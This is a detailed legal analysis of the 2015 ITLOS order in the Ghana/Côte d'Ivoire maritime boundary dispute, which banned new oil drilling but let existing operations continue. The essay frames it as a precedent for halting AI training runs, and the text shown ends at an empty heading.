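# The 2015 Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire order: a ban on new oil drilling that let existing operations continue, and its bearing on halts to AI training

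## The dispute, the oil project and the court's power to act before judgment

On 25 April 2015, a five-judge panel of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) ordered Ghana to ensure that no new oil drilling took place in a stretch of the Atlantic that Côte d'Ivoire also claimed. ITLOS, based in Hamburg, hears disputes under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and it had formed the panel, called the Special Chamber, for this one case. Côte d'Ivoire had asked for a full suspension of oil work in the area, but the judges refused, and Ghana's contractors kept working on wells they had already drilled. The order stayed in force until 23 September 2017, when the Special Chamber gave its final judgment and drew a boundary that left the main oil fields with Ghana.

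Provisional measures are binding instructions that a court gives before judgment to preserve what is in dispute until it rules. This order banned new drilling and let existing operations continue. A halt to new AI training runs (the computations that produce AI models) that let people keep using existing models would have to draw a similar line, and the judges explained why they drew theirs where they did. Their reasons are hard to follow without knowing the geography of the dispute and something about how companies build an offshore oil field.

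### Two lines and a triangle

Ghana lies east of Côte d'Ivoire, and both coasts face south onto the Gulf of Guinea. The two governments agree that their land border ends at boundary post 55, close to the shore, but they had never signed a treaty on how the border continues out to sea. Under the Convention, a coastal state has the sole right to explore and exploit the seabed off its coast and to authorise drilling there, so the position of the maritime boundary determines which state may license drilling for any oil there.

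Ghana draws an equidistance line, on which every point is equally far from the nearest point on each country's coast. Côte d'Ivoire's line starts from almost the same place but heads further east. According to *Dispute Concerning Delimitation of the Maritime Boundary between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire* (2024), a published report of the case, Côte d'Ivoire later argued for a line that left the coast on a bearing of 168.7°, about eleven degrees east of due south. The two lines spread apart as they run seaward, and the disputed area is the long triangle of water and seabed between them, with its tip at the coast.

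Côte d'Ivoire's *Request for the Prescription of Provisional Measures* (2015) put the disputed triangle at about 30,000 km² within 200 nautical miles of the shore, roughly the area of Belgium. Ghana had awarded nine blocks (areas that a government licenses to an oil company) wholly or partly inside it. The blocks extended about 160 km from the coast and covered about 5,000 km² of the disputed area, or a sixth of it. Seven of the nine dated from 2013 and 2014, which Côte d'Ivoire presented as a rush to change the situation before anyone could rule on the border.

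Côte d'Ivoire produced a third line by recalculating the equidistance line from recent coastal surveys, and found that Ghana's version did not match it. By this calculation, two oil deposits, Tano West and Enyenra, straddled the true equidistance line, so part of each would lie outside Ghana's claim even under Ghana's own method. In its written statement opposing the request, Ghana (2015) called the recalculated line "manifestly flawed and deceptive".

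### Fifty years of practice, or no boundary at all

Ghana argued that the two states had followed one equidistance line for decades and that the judges had only to confirm it. Ghana's written statement starts from a 1968 map on which Ghana divided its offshore waters into 22 concession blocks, with the equidistance line as the outer edge of the westernmost. In October 1970 Côte d'Ivoire granted an Esso-led consortium a concession whose eastern edge followed the same line. Two days later President Félix Houphouët-Boigny signed a decree that described this edge as "the border line separating the Ivory Coast from Ghana". By the end of the decade the oil company Phillips held concessions from both governments that met at the line.

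ITLOS's *Delimitation Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire* (2017), the final judgment, contains the fuller argument that Ghana made in the later proceedings. Ghana pointed out that Côte d'Ivoire had drilled at least 212 offshore wells, none of them east of the line. When a survey ship needed to cross the line, even just to turn round, each government asked the other for permission. Ghana submitted 62 maps and challenged Côte d'Ivoire to produce one from before 2009 that showed the border anywhere else. Ghana said investors had relied on all this when they put more than US$4.5 billion into the area.

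Côte d'Ivoire answered that the lines used for oil licences are not borders. A government that keeps its licences on its own side of a rough line may be avoiding a quarrel while the border is unsettled. Documents from both governments supported this position. Côte d'Ivoire's 1975 decree renewing the Esso permit stated that the coordinates of the relevant points could not count as limits of national jurisdiction. In October 2011, Ghana's energy minister wrote to Tullow Oil, one of Ghana's licensees, that the two countries "have not yet delimited their maritime boundary", which is hard to reconcile with Ghana's claim that a boundary had existed for half a century.

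There is less evidence that Côte d'Ivoire protested. It relied on a 1992 telegram in which it asked both countries not to drill in the undefined zone until their border commission met. Ghana replied that this was an internal message that had never reached it, and that it first saw the text at the 2015 hearing. Côte d'Ivoire also attributed its long silence to its internal conflicts between 1992 and 2007. Ghana answered that the Ivorian government had granted concessions and rewritten its petroleum law during those years.

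Ghana also complained that Côte d'Ivoire's claim kept changing. Côte d'Ivoire says that it proposed a line as early as 1988, by extending the last segment of the land border straight out to sea. Proper negotiations opened in July 2008, at the first meeting of a joint border commission. At the second, on 23 February 2009, Côte d'Ivoire proposed a meridian, a line running north and south. It repeated that proposal in May 2010 and objected to the equidistance method, arguing that the line would slant across the front of the Ivorian coast and cut off its reach into the ocean. In November 2011 it switched to a bisector, which is drawn by reducing each coast to a straight line and halving the angle between them. Côte d'Ivoire kept to the bisector at the tenth and last meeting, in May 2014, but now justified it by coastal erosion, the inward curve of its shore and the regional geography of the Gulf.

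Ghana attributed the timing of the February 2009 proposal to oil. Drillers had found signs of oil in the Jubilee field in 2007, and they found more in what became the TEN field in March 2009. These dates only partly fit Ghana's suspicion, because the TEN discovery came just after the proposal and Jubilee lies outside the triangle, on Ghana's side even of the line that Côte d'Ivoire claimed in 2015. A state can have a mixed motive and still have a sound legal claim, and the Special Chamber did not have to choose between the two accounts of the history in April 2015.

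### The TEN field in April 2015

TEN stands for Tweneboa, Enyenra and Ntomme, three oil fields that lie entirely inside the disputed area. Tullow Oil operated them under licence from Ghana, and it also held licences from Côte d'Ivoire on the other side of the equidistance line. Exploration in the TEN block ran from 2006 to May 2013 and included 12 wells, by Côte d'Ivoire's count. Ghana's authorities then approved a plan to develop the fields. By early 2015 contractors were installing permanent equipment on the seabed, and satellite images showed ships and drilling platforms at the site. Commercial production was due to begin in 2016. Tullow's chief operating officer, Paul McDade, gave evidence for Ghana that the company had spent over US$3 billion in the disputed area.

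When the judges considered the case, the project was well past exploration but had not yet sold any oil. Which work they could stop, and what harm stopping it would do, depended on how such a project proceeds.

An offshore oil project begins with a seismic survey, which involves no drilling. A ship sends pulses of sound into the seabed and records the echoes from the rock layers below. If the echoes look promising, the company drills an exploration well to find out whether there is oil, and then appraisal wells further out to learn how far the deposit extends. In its request, Côte d'Ivoire classes all of this as exploration. Exploitation follows, starting with development, when the company drills more wells, connects them to a production facility and installs the processing and transport equipment. It then moves to production, when it extracts and processes the oil.

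Within development, drilling a well and completing it are separate jobs. In drilling, a rig cuts a hole down to the oil-bearing rock and lines it with steel pipe and cement. Before the well can produce, the crew has to complete it by running a narrower pipe down the inside, fitting valves and opening a path from the rock into the well. A company can wait between the two jobs, and may drill several wells before it goes back to complete them.

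Some wells are used to inject water rather than produce oil. As oil leaves a reservoir, the pressure in the rock falls and the flow weakens, so operators pump water down injection wells to keep the pressure up and push oil towards the producing wells. Injection wells have to be drilled and completed like any other well.

Of all these steps, only drilling makes a new hole in the seabed. A ban on drilling is therefore much narrower than a ban on all oil work, and a company with enough drilled wells can keep building towards production during the ban. The two countries disagreed about how many wells the area already held. Côte d'Ivoire counted 34 drilling operations between 2009 and 2014 and only four before that. Ghana put the total at more than 20 wells and named five drilled between 1970 and 2008.

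### From arbitration to the hearing

The joint border commission met ten times between July 2008 and May 2014 and settled nothing. It planned an eleventh meeting in Accra for the end of September 2014, and Ghana sent over a draft agenda on 15 September. On 19 September Ghana called the meeting off, citing "unforeseen circumstances", and a few hours later it delivered notice that it was taking the dispute to arbitration.

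Ghana first had to withdraw a declaration, on file since 2009, that kept its boundary disputes out of the Convention's compulsory procedures. It tried to do so on 19 September, but the UN Secretary-General did not accept the notice because a deputy minister had signed it, and the withdrawal was recorded only on 22 September. That may be why Ghana's written statement dates the start of proceedings to 22 September, while other documents give the 19th. Ghana's minister for justice, Marietta Brew Appiah-Oppong, then announced that oil companies could keep operating during the arbitration, which might take up to three years. Côte d'Ivoire took this to mean that Ghana did not intend to wait for the ruling it had just requested.

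On 3 December 2014 the two governments signed a special agreement that moved the case from arbitration to a special chamber of ITLOS. According to the court's chronology, *Dispute concerning delimitation of the maritime boundary between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire*, ITLOS formed the Special Chamber on 12 January 2015, with Boualem Bouguetaia as president. The other members were Judges Wolfrum and Paik and two judges ad hoc, Thomas Mensah and Ronny Abraham. A party picks a judge ad hoc for a single case, and Ghana picked Mensah. On 24 February Bouguetaia set a timetable under which written arguments could run to October 2016.

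Côte d'Ivoire filed its request for provisional measures three days later, on 27 February, mainly because of the timetable. Under that timetable, no judgment could come before the second half of 2017, but TEN would start producing oil in 2016. Without an interim order, production would run for a year or more before the court decided who owned the oil.

Tullow Oil's *Ghana and Cote d'Ivoire maritime boundary arbitration update* (2015) told investors in March that the request, if granted, would suspend work in the area containing TEN. Ghana filed its written statement on 23 March. The Special Chamber heard both sides in four sittings on 29 and 30 March and delivered its order on 25 April, eight weeks after the request.

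### The five requests

Côte d'Ivoire asked the Special Chamber to order Ghana to:

1. take all steps to suspend all ongoing oil exploration and exploitation in the disputed area;
2. grant no new permits for oil exploration or exploitation there;
3. prevent any use, to Côte d'Ivoire's detriment, of information from past, present or future exploration in the area;
4. take all necessary steps, in general, to preserve the continental shelf, its subsoil and the waters above it;
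5. refrain from any unilateral action that risked prejudice to Côte d'Ivoire's rights or might aggravate the dispute.

The first request was the most consequential. It would have applied to every rig, every half-finished well and every pipe-laying ship at TEN. Bankes (2015), in *ITLOS Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures with Respect to Oil and Gas*, a commentary published within weeks of the order, called the request very far-reaching given how much development had already taken place. The second request covered only licences that Ghana had not yet granted. None of the five requests mentions drilling by name, although the eventual order centred on it.

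Ghana asked the judges to reject every measure Côte d'Ivoire had requested. But the Tribunal's rules allow a chamber to order measures that differ in whole or in part from those requested, according to ITLOS's *Special Chamber Prescribes Provisional Measures* (2015).

### Article 290 and its tests

The power comes from Article 290 of the Convention. Under paragraph 1, a court that has a dispute properly before it may order "any provisional measures which it considers appropriate under the circumstances" on either of two grounds. The first is to preserve the respective rights of the parties, which include the rights of the state that would have to obey the order as well as those of the state that wants it. The second is to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, and a court can act on this ground even where neither side's claim to the seabed is at risk. The measures last only until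 the final decision.

Paragraph 6 of Article 290 requires the parties to comply promptly with the court's orders under that article. These orders are legally binding even though they do not decide who owns the seabed, so Ghana had to comply while it waited for a judgment it expected to win.

Article 290 leaves much to the judges' discretion. Paragraph 1 sets only one threshold, prima facie jurisdiction, which means that the court must appear, at first sight, to have the power to decide the underlying case. Ghana accepted that Côte d'Ivoire had met this requirement, since both states had signed the special agreement, but did not accept that it had met any other. Courts have developed the remaining tests for the protection of rights through their decisions.

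After considering jurisdiction, the judges ask whether the applicant has shown that the rights it claims are at least plausible. A state with a fairly weak boundary claim can pass this test, because the judges do not ask whether it will win. According to an *Introductory Note* on the Tribunal's work in 2015, the Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire order was the first in which ITLOS adopted the test.

There must also be a link between the right and the measure, meaning that the order has to protect what the applicant claims in the main case. A state suing over oil in the seabed could not, for instance, obtain an order about tuna fishing.

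A request is urgent only if the risk is real and imminent, meaning that the damage could happen before the final judgment. For Côte d'Ivoire, the relevant period was the roughly two and a half years between its request and the earliest likely ruling. Ghana thought Côte d'Ivoire had undermined its own claim of urgency by watching the drilling for years before it went to the judges.

The last test is irreparable prejudice, damage to a right that neither money nor a later judgment could fully undo. ITLOS usually combines it with urgency, requiring "a real and imminent risk that irreparable prejudice may be caused", a formula Bankes quotes from the 2010 order in the *M/V "Louisa"* case. The test is hard to pass in an oil dispute because oil has a market price. If Ghana pumped oil that turned out to be Ivorian, it could count the barrels and pay for them, which Ghana called a "paradigm case where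 damages would provide a complete remedy". Côte d'Ivoire therefore needed to identify some harm that money could not repair.

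## The harm that justified an order: permanent change to the seabed and loss of secret information

Before considering harm, the judges had to decide whether Côte d'Ivoire had shown any right worth protecting. Bankes lists three rights that Côte d'Ivoire claimed the Convention gives to a coastal state alone. The first was the right to explore and exploit the seabed by surveying it, drilling it and installing equipment there. The second was sole access to confidential information about the seabed's resources. The third was the freedom to choose which oil companies worked in the area and on what terms, including environmental terms.

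### A claim that only had to be plausible

Ghana thought the Ivorian case was weak, mainly because Côte d'Ivoire had not objected in time, and wanted the judges to take this into account. The judges declined to compare the two sides' claims. According to ITLOS's summary of the order, they found that Côte d'Ivoire had presented enough material to show that its rights were plausible. They also found the necessary link between those rights and the measures it requested.

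The plausibility test was easy to meet, and the best evidence is the opinion of the judge Ghana had picked. In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Mensah*, Mensah (2015) wrote that he did not think Côte d'Ivoire's claim had "serious prospects of success on the merits". He still agreed that it was plausible, because he accepted plausibility as the only test that applied before the judges dealt with the merits. He also agreed that Ghana's activities posed an imminent risk to the rights Côte d'Ivoire claimed, and he voted for every measure in the order.

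There is a practical case for such a low threshold. In April 2015 neither side had filed its full argument on the boundary, and a stricter test would have required the judges to assess half a century of maps and concessions after two days of hearings. But the test excludes very few claims. Even a state that drew an ambitious line across its neighbour's oil field might pass it, so most of the protection against opportunistic claims has to come from the requirement of irreparable prejudice.

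The judges considered what would follow if they later awarded Côte d'Ivoire "all or any part" of the disputed area, so Côte d'Ivoire did not need to be right about its own line. A boundary slightly east of Ghana's would have been enough, and Côte d'Ivoire had argued that a correctly drawn equidistance line would give it part of the Enyenra deposit.

### Oil that money could replace

The judges agreed with Ghana that any lost oil revenue "could be the subject of adequate compensation in the future". Ghana had told them that operators routinely keep detailed records of the petroleum they recover, for production and revenue accounting, so the sum could be calculated. The finding rested on the assumption that Ghana would owe compensation if it lost, which the 2017 judgment undercut.

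This was a large concession to Ghana, because oil was the reason the boundary mattered. The income Côte d'Ivoire might lose if Ghana sold oil that turned out to be Ivorian did not justify an order.

Côte d'Ivoire had also argued that a sovereign state has a right to decide when, how and under what conditions to exploit its oil, and whether to exploit it at all. Paying for the barrels would not restore the option of leaving them in the ground. This seems a stronger argument than the one about revenue, since nobody can usefully return pumped oil to the reservoir. The finding on revenue covers the price of the oil but not that choice. If the judges had treated the loss of the choice as irreparable in itself, they would have struggled to let Ghana produce from wells it had already drilled. They relied instead on the permanent physical change that drilling makes to the seabed.

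### Rock that nobody can put back

Côte d'Ivoire argued that drilling is irreversible by nature. The drill crushes rock, which nobody can reconstitute. An operator can plug an abandoned well with cement, but the lining stays in the hole and the subsoil never returns to its earlier state. Ghana again replied that damages would be enough to remedy any such harm.

On this point the judges agreed with Côte d'Ivoire. They noted that Ghana's exploration and exploitation would change the physical characteristics of the continental shelf. As a general test, they said that a risk of irreparable prejudice exists in particular where activities cause "significant and permanent modification of the physical character of the area in dispute" and money cannot fully make up for it. They held that no compensation of any kind could restore the seabed and subsoil to their former condition. If Côte d'Ivoire later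 won all or part of the area, it would receive a permanently altered seabed.

The judges used the same reasoning to find the matter urgent, despite Ghana's complaint about Côte d'Ivoire's long delay. The work Ghana still planned to do could cause the damage before they ruled on the boundary, so they found the risk imminent.

The argument has a gap, because a loss can be compensated even when what was there before cannot be restored. An insurer, for example, can compensate the owner of a house that has burnt down. If the impossibility of restoration were enough, even a trivial permanent mark on the seabed would count as irreparable prejudice. Only the word "significant" rules that out, and ITLOS's summary of the reasoning gives no number of wells or extent of damage at which a change becomes significant. The finding makes more sense if the harm was to a state's control over its seabed. Money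 can compensate the state for oil taken from a well that another government authorised, but it cannot restore the state's chance to refuse a permanent change to its seabed.

Bankes doubts that the test suits a project as advanced as this one. Once a company has drilled a discovery well, with results that would lead any prudent operator to continue, the seabed is already damaged, and he finds it hard to see how another well into the same geological structure causes irreparable harm. The objection is strong at TEN, which already had a dozen exploration wells. Each new well may still be a fresh wrong, just as a landowner who finds one trench across a field has not thereby agreed to a second. But that does not show that money couldn't make up for the harm of a thirteenth well, and on that question Bankes has the stronger argument.

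### The Aegean survey ship and the Guyanese drilling rig

The idea that physical damage separates serious cases from the rest goes back at least to the *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf Case* (1976), an interim order from the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. In 1973 Turkey had given its state petroleum company permits to explore an area that included seabed Greece claimed for its Aegean islands. In early August 1976 observers saw a Turkish research ship, the *MTA Sismik I*, carrying out seismic surveys there on three successive days. Greece asked the court on 10 August to stop all exploration and scientific research in the disputed waters unless both governments consented.

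Turkey stayed away from the hearings but sent written observations. It argued that exploration could not take away any rights Greece might have, and that Greece could receive compensation if it suffered harm. The court refused the Greek request by twelve votes to one, with Michel Stassinopoulos, the judge Greece had appointed for the case, dissenting.

Greece had to show a risk of irreparable prejudice, and the court found none in Turkey's surveys. The vessel crossed the surface and used small underwater explosions as its source of sound, and Greece had not alleged any risk of physical damage to the seabed or its resources. The surveys were transitory and left no installations behind, and nobody suggested that Turkey had begun to take the resources. The court accepted that such surveys might infringe Greece's exclusive right of exploration if Greece won the case, but it held that a possible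 infringement was not enough to justify using what it called an "exceptional power".

In the 1976 order, the court listed things that were absent from the Greek complaint, but it did not rule that any one of them would always justify an order. The list also included the "actual appropriation" of natural resources, which would naturally describe pumping oil. In 2015 the Special Chamber found irreparable harm in physical damage to the seabed but treated the income from oil production as something money could replace. Its result was therefore narrower than a reader of the 1976 list might have expected.

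Drilling itself was at issue in a dispute between Guyana and Suriname, neighbours on the north-eastern coast of South America. According to the International Law Observer's *Guyana Suriname arbitration under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention*, Guyana had granted the company CGX an oil concession in waters that both countries claimed, and CGX carried out seismic tests in 1999 and planned to start exploratory drilling in June 2000. The two governments exchanged diplomatic letters about the exploration. Suriname then sent two gunboats, which forced the rig to withdraw before it could drill, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Suriname, Guyana maritime boundary dispute settled*.

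Guyana began an arbitration in 2004, and a tribunal of five gave its decision on 17 September 2007. The United Nations' *Award in the arbitration regarding the delimitation of the maritime boundary* (2007) set a boundary that mostly followed the equidistance line and gave Guyana undisputed title to the place where the gunboats had confronted the rig. The arbitrators held that Suriname had unlawfully threatened force, and they rejected its defence that this was ordinary law enforcement. They did not assess how far Suriname was liable for the injury, because they considered that awarding the area to Guyana had sufficiently addressed it.

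The arbitrators considered what oil work a state may do alone under a different part of the Convention from the one at issue in 2015. Articles 74(3) and 83(3) require neighbours that have not yet agreed a boundary to make every effort to reach practical interim arrangements, and to avoid jeopardising or hampering a final agreement. The arbitrators decided that a state may generally carry out seismic exploration without its neighbour's consent, but needs consent to exploit oil and gas or to do anything else that causes permanent physical change to the marine environment. Bankes reads the award as separating seismic work from any activity that disturbs the seabed, as drilling even a single exploratory well does.

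The arbitrators gave two reasons for drawing the line there. The first was that boundary disputes take a long time, and tribunals should be "careful not to stifle" economic development while they last, but neither state should be able to affect the other's rights permanently. The second came from the Aegean case. Courts order interim measures only against irreparable prejudice, and the arbitrators reasoned that conduct serious enough for such an order would "easily meet the lower threshold" of hampering an agreement. They therefore used the risk of physical damage to the seabed, a criterion from the law on interim measures, to interpret the wider duty.

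An activity that justifies an interim order will also hamper an agreement, but not every activity that hampers an agreement causes irreparable prejudice. A lawyer citing the 2007 award in favour of a drilling ban therefore also has to rely on the 1976 order, in a case that involved no drilling and in which the court refused to order interim measures. The two decisions suggest that drilling would count as irreparable harm, but neither contains an interim order against it.

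Bankes points out that Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire both cited the two decisions in their pleadings, but the Special Chamber mentioned neither. Some influence seems likely, because the Chamber's phrase about permanent modification of an area's physical character is very close to the "permanent physical change" of the 2007 award. Bankes concludes that the 2015 order is, on its face, consistent with both decisions, which is a fair reading on damage to the seabed.

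### Information that Ghana could share but not give back

The decisions on secret information are harder to reconcile. Côte d'Ivoire argued that once Ghana and private oil companies had data about its resources, nobody could undo the collection and circulation of that data. It feared the effect on its dealings with investors. A government selling exploration rights is in a weaker position when the buyer knows more than it does about what lies under the seabed. If companies have heard that a block holds little oil, the government can no longer charge them for the chance of a large find.

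Ghana replied that no particular provision of the Convention supports an exclusive right to such information. It also said it was recording everything its licensees learned and would be able to give the records to Côte d'Ivoire if the judges ordered it at the end of the case. Mensah treated this as a written undertaking and noted that the Special Chamber had placed it on record.

The judges accepted that the undertaking dealt with part of the problem. Handing over the records would give Côte d'Ivoire access to them, but Ghana and the companies would still know what they had learned. The right at stake was exclusive knowledge, and the judges held that losing it would create "a risk of irreversible prejudice".

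Before making that finding, the judges had to answer Ghana's objection that a right to exclusive access to the information did not exist. They reasoned that a coastal state's rights over its shelf include everything "necessary for and connected with" exploring and exploiting its resources, and that exclusive access to information about those resources was "plausibly among those rights". Because the right only had to be plausible at this stage, Côte d'Ivoire did not have to prove that the seabed was Ivorian, or that the Convention gives the owner of a seabed a monopoly on knowledge about it.

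Greece had made almost the same argument in 1976, claiming that Turkish surveys would destroy its exclusive knowledge of the seabed and weaken its bargaining position with companies that might buy licences. The International Court of Justice held that such a breach, if Greece proved it, "might be capable of reparation by appropriate means", and therefore found that it posed no risk of irreparable prejudice. The Special Chamber found that the same kind of loss did pose such a risk.

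The 2015 ruling on information looks like a real departure from the 1976 order, and the judges did not explain it, since they did not mention the earlier order. Ghana's licensees had years of well results, which are firmer evidence of oil than a seismic survey, but the 1976 court's answer depended on whether the harm could be repaired, not on how much Turkey had learned. The word "might" makes the 1976 finding tentative, which leaves some room for a later court to differ.

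The judges' remedy was milder than their reasoning. Measure (1)(b) requires Ghana to prevent anyone from using unpublished data from past, ongoing or future exploration in the disputed area to Côte d'Ivoire's detriment. Ghana remains free to collect more information, provided that it does not drill new wells to do so. Bankes finds it surprising that the measure allows this, given that the judges seemed to accept that new information in the hands of oil companies could harm the area's eventual owner. He also points out that the measure mentions only exploration, and he sees no clear reason to exclude data from production. A company also cannot forget what it has learned, so if it later bids for an Ivorian licence, it will be hard to show that its private knowledge of the geology affected its offer.

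The judges found that both the drilling and the loss of secrecy risked irreversible harm. Their reason for prohibiting new drilling was the physical change a new well would make to the seabed, and they did not stop Ghana from gathering information as such.

### No proof of imminent danger to the sea

The judges treated permanent damage to the seabed as an injury to Côte d'Ivoire's rights, separate from the question of environmental harm. Côte d'Ivoire also made an environmental argument, but did not provide enough evidence for it. It alleged that Ghana's oil and gas legislation was "out of step with international standards" and that production at the Jubilee field, just outside the disputed area, had already revealed many technical failings.

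In paragraph 67 of the order, the judges found too little evidence that Ghana's activities created an imminent risk of serious harm to the marine environment. They needed only to understand what a drill does to know that drilling permanently alters rock, but to find an imminent danger to the sea, they needed some reason to expect serious pollution or other damage from this particular work before the final judgment. Criticism of Ghana's laws and of its record at another field might show that its supervision was poor, but it would not establish how likely an accident was at the TEN field, or how soon one might happen.

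The judges also called the risk of serious harm a matter of great concern, and they recalled that the Convention obliges every state to protect the marine environment, even while it exploits its own resources. They cited earlier ITLOS decisions about the duty to cooperate in preventing pollution, including a 2001 order in a dispute between Ireland and the United Kingdom and a 2003 order in one between Malaysia and Singapore. They therefore concluded, at paragraph 72, that both countries should act with "prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm.

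The Special Chamber used that phrase to support duties about how the work should proceed. On a strict precautionary approach, a court might go further and suspend an activity because it could cause grave damage, without waiting for proof that the damage was close. Measure (1)(c) required Ghana to monitor strictly and continuously everything it did or authorised in the disputed area, to prevent serious harm. Measure (1)(d) required both countries to take all necessary steps to prevent such harm and to cooperate in doing so. These duties covered work that the judges allowed to continue, and Ghana had to meet them even though Côte d'Ivoire had failed to prove its environmental case.

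The judges also saw a risk in stopping work. They refused a full suspension partly because they thought installed equipment could endanger the sea if left to deteriorate.

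## Why ongoing operations were not suspended

The judges had found that Ghana's oil work risked harm that money could not repair. Côte d'Ivoire's first request would have stopped all of that work, but the judges stopped only part of it and explained why in paragraphs 97 to 102 of the order. Bankes notes that they were unanimous, so Ronny Abraham, the judge Côte d'Ivoire had picked, also supported the refusal to stop all the work.

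The judges recalled that they could order something other than what Côte d'Ivoire had requested, so they did not have to choose between a full suspension and nothing. In their view, suspending Ghana's ongoing activities, meaning work on wells where drilling had already taken place, would risk considerable financial loss for Ghana and its concessionaires, the companies that held its licences. It could also seriously endanger the marine environment, in particular because equipment would deteriorate. The judges concluded that a full suspension would "cause prejudice to the rights claimed by Ghana and create an undue burden on ...". Given this burden and the danger to the marine environment, they chose a ban on new drilling as the appropriate way to protect Côte d'Ivoire.

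The ban on new drilling was also a burden on Ghana, which is why the judges needed the word "undue". They accepted that Ghana should give up new drilling for two years or more to protect Côte d'Ivoire's claim, even though that claim might fail. But they thought that suspending existing operations as well, as Côte d'Ivoire wanted, would burden Ghana too much.

### Five requests and five measures

The order contains as many measures as Côte d'Ivoire had requested, but only the one on information follows a request closely.

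| What Côte d'Ivoire requested | What the Special Chamber ordered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend all ongoing oil exploration and exploitation in the disputed area | (a) Ghana must ensure that no new drilling takes place there, by Ghana or under its control | Reduced to new drilling |
| Grant no new permits for exploration or exploitation there | Nothing equivalent | Not granted |
| Prevent any use of exploration information to Côte d'Ivoire's detriment | (b) The same duty, except for information already in the public domain | Largely granted |
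| Take all necessary steps to preserve the continental shelf, its subsoil and the waters above | (c) Ghana must monitor all its activities strictly and continuously to prevent serious harm to the marine environment; (d) both states must prevent such harm and cooperate | Limited to serious harm, with duties on both states |
| Refrain from unilateral action that risks prejudice to Côte d'Ivoire's rights or might aggravate the dispute | (e) Both states must cooperate and refrain from unilateral action that might aggravate the dispute | Half granted, with duties on both states |

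Côte d'Ivoire's fifth request was that Ghana avoid any unilateral action that risked prejudicing Ivorian rights or aggravating the dispute. The judges ordered only the second part. They had just held that Ghana's activities risked prejudicing those rights, so including the first part could have brought back the full suspension they were refusing.

The order also left Ghana free to grant new permits. Mensah treats this as a deliberate refusal. He lists a ban on new permits and a full suspension as the main measures Côte d'Ivoire wanted, and he endorses the decision, "in effect", to reject both. The reasons in paragraphs 97 to 102 don't explain the refusal to ban permits, because Ghana could have obeyed such a ban without idling any rigs. A more likely explanation is that a permit changes nothing on the seabed. A company with a new licence could not drill before the judgment, and if Côte d'Ivoire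 won the area, a Ghanaian licence there would be worth little.

New licences could still have harmed Côte d'Ivoire, since each licensee would be another company with a contract and a reason to resist a change of owner. But issuing them would have been risky for Ghana, because measure (e) forbids unilateral action that might aggravate the dispute, and a new licence in contested waters could well do that.

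### What Ghana said it would lose

Ghana relied on four witness statements, from Tullow, the national petroleum corporation, the finance ministry and the Environmental Protection Agency. One of its lawyers, Clara Brillembourg, described the costs to the judges on 29 March, according to ITLOS's transcript. Exploration and appraisal in the block that contains TEN had cost US$1 billion. The development of TEN, by then about half finished, had required another US$4 billion in lump-sum contracts with firms around the world, of which US$2 billion had already been paid. Tullow's Paul McDade described a network of contractors, subcontractors, local communities and lenders, and said that nobody could stop such a project midstream without "enormous adverse financial consequences". Tullow estimated that a suspension would add between US$1 billion and US$2 billion to the project's cost.

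The finance ministry's figures were larger but less precise. Its witness, Joseph Asenso, said Ghana expected US$2.2 billion in revenue from TEN in 2017, more than its education budget and over two and a half times its annual budget for health services. He warned of loan defaults and pressure on the currency. He also said that earmarked petroleum funds were paying for every infrastructure project in the 2015 budget.

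That last point is weaker evidence than it seems, because TEN had not yet sold any oil. The money for roads and schools in 2015 must have come from Jubilee, which Côte d'Ivoire had not asked anyone to shut. The 2017 forecast is more relevant, but it came from the ministry that would receive the money, and it was more than double the roughly US$1 billion that Ghana said it had received from oil in 2014. The judges called the risk of loss considerable without adopting any of these figures.

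Philippe Sands, also for Ghana, argued the next afternoon that an oil company cannot "down tools" and start again months or years later, according to ITLOS's transcript. He said that halting a project ten years into its life would turn it "from a going concern to a graveyard concern". He added that equipment would degrade and Ghana might lose its contractors. Mensah also records a claim that some of the wells already drilled might flood and seriously damage the marine environment.

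Côte d'Ivoire dismissed the witness statements as self-serving, and they were at least partly so, since Tullow and the finance ministry both stood to lose from a suspension. But Côte d'Ivoire called no witnesses of its own and did not ask to cross-examine Ghana's, so the judges had no competing estimate of the cost. Given that evidence, they were fairly cautious in calling the cost "considerable".

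### A delay of one year or of more than two

Alain Pellet replied for Côte d'Ivoire that it wanted only to pause the project. Its request, which Sands quoted back to the judges, was for "merely a delay of around one year" in exploiting the oil. Pellet called the delay a momentary harm that left Ghana's rights "in no way threatened", and argued that Ghana had accepted the risk of losses when it granted the permits.

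He had a point that the oil would stay in the rock until the winner was ready to produce it. His figure of a single year is harder to accept. It seems to run from TEN's planned start in mid-2016 to a judgment in the second half of 2017, but the first request would have stopped construction as well as production. In April 2015 the contractors had more than a year of work left, and all of it would have remained when the judgment came in September 2017. Even if work had resumed immediately, TEN would have started about two years and five months late.

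Pellet's argument about risk was stronger. Sands replied that the permits dated from 2006 and that Côte d'Ivoire had not objected for at least five years. That is a good answer for the early exploration money but a poor one for the US$4 billion, because Ghana and Tullow committed most of it after Côte d'Ivoire had told them that it contested the area. Brillembourg herself said that Côte d'Ivoire objected to Tullow and the other companies in late 2011. Exploration went on until May 2013, and the development of TEN followed.

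According to ITLOS's transcript, on the morning of 30 March another Ivorian lawyer, Adama Kamara, accused Ghana of stalling the boundary talks so that it could continue its activities and rely on a status quo. The judges' reasoning gives this complaint some force, because if the cost of stopping counts against a halt, a state can improve its position by spending quickly in a disputed area.

Côte d'Ivoire could have limited the problem by going to court sooner. Pierre Klein, speaking for Ghana, pointed out that it could have sought interim measures as soon as Ghana began the arbitration in September 2014, but waited until the end of February 2015. Before September 2014, Côte d'Ivoire had much less choice because of Ghana's 2009 declaration.

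By the time the judges ruled, the money had been spent and the wells had been drilled. Suspending the project would have added waste without undoing the drilling, and the judges could still consider whether Ghana had behaved properly when they reached the merits. The ban on new drilling also limited the incentive to rush, because once the order was in force, Ghana could not drill more wells to increase the amount of work allowed to continue.

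### Weighing both sides' rights

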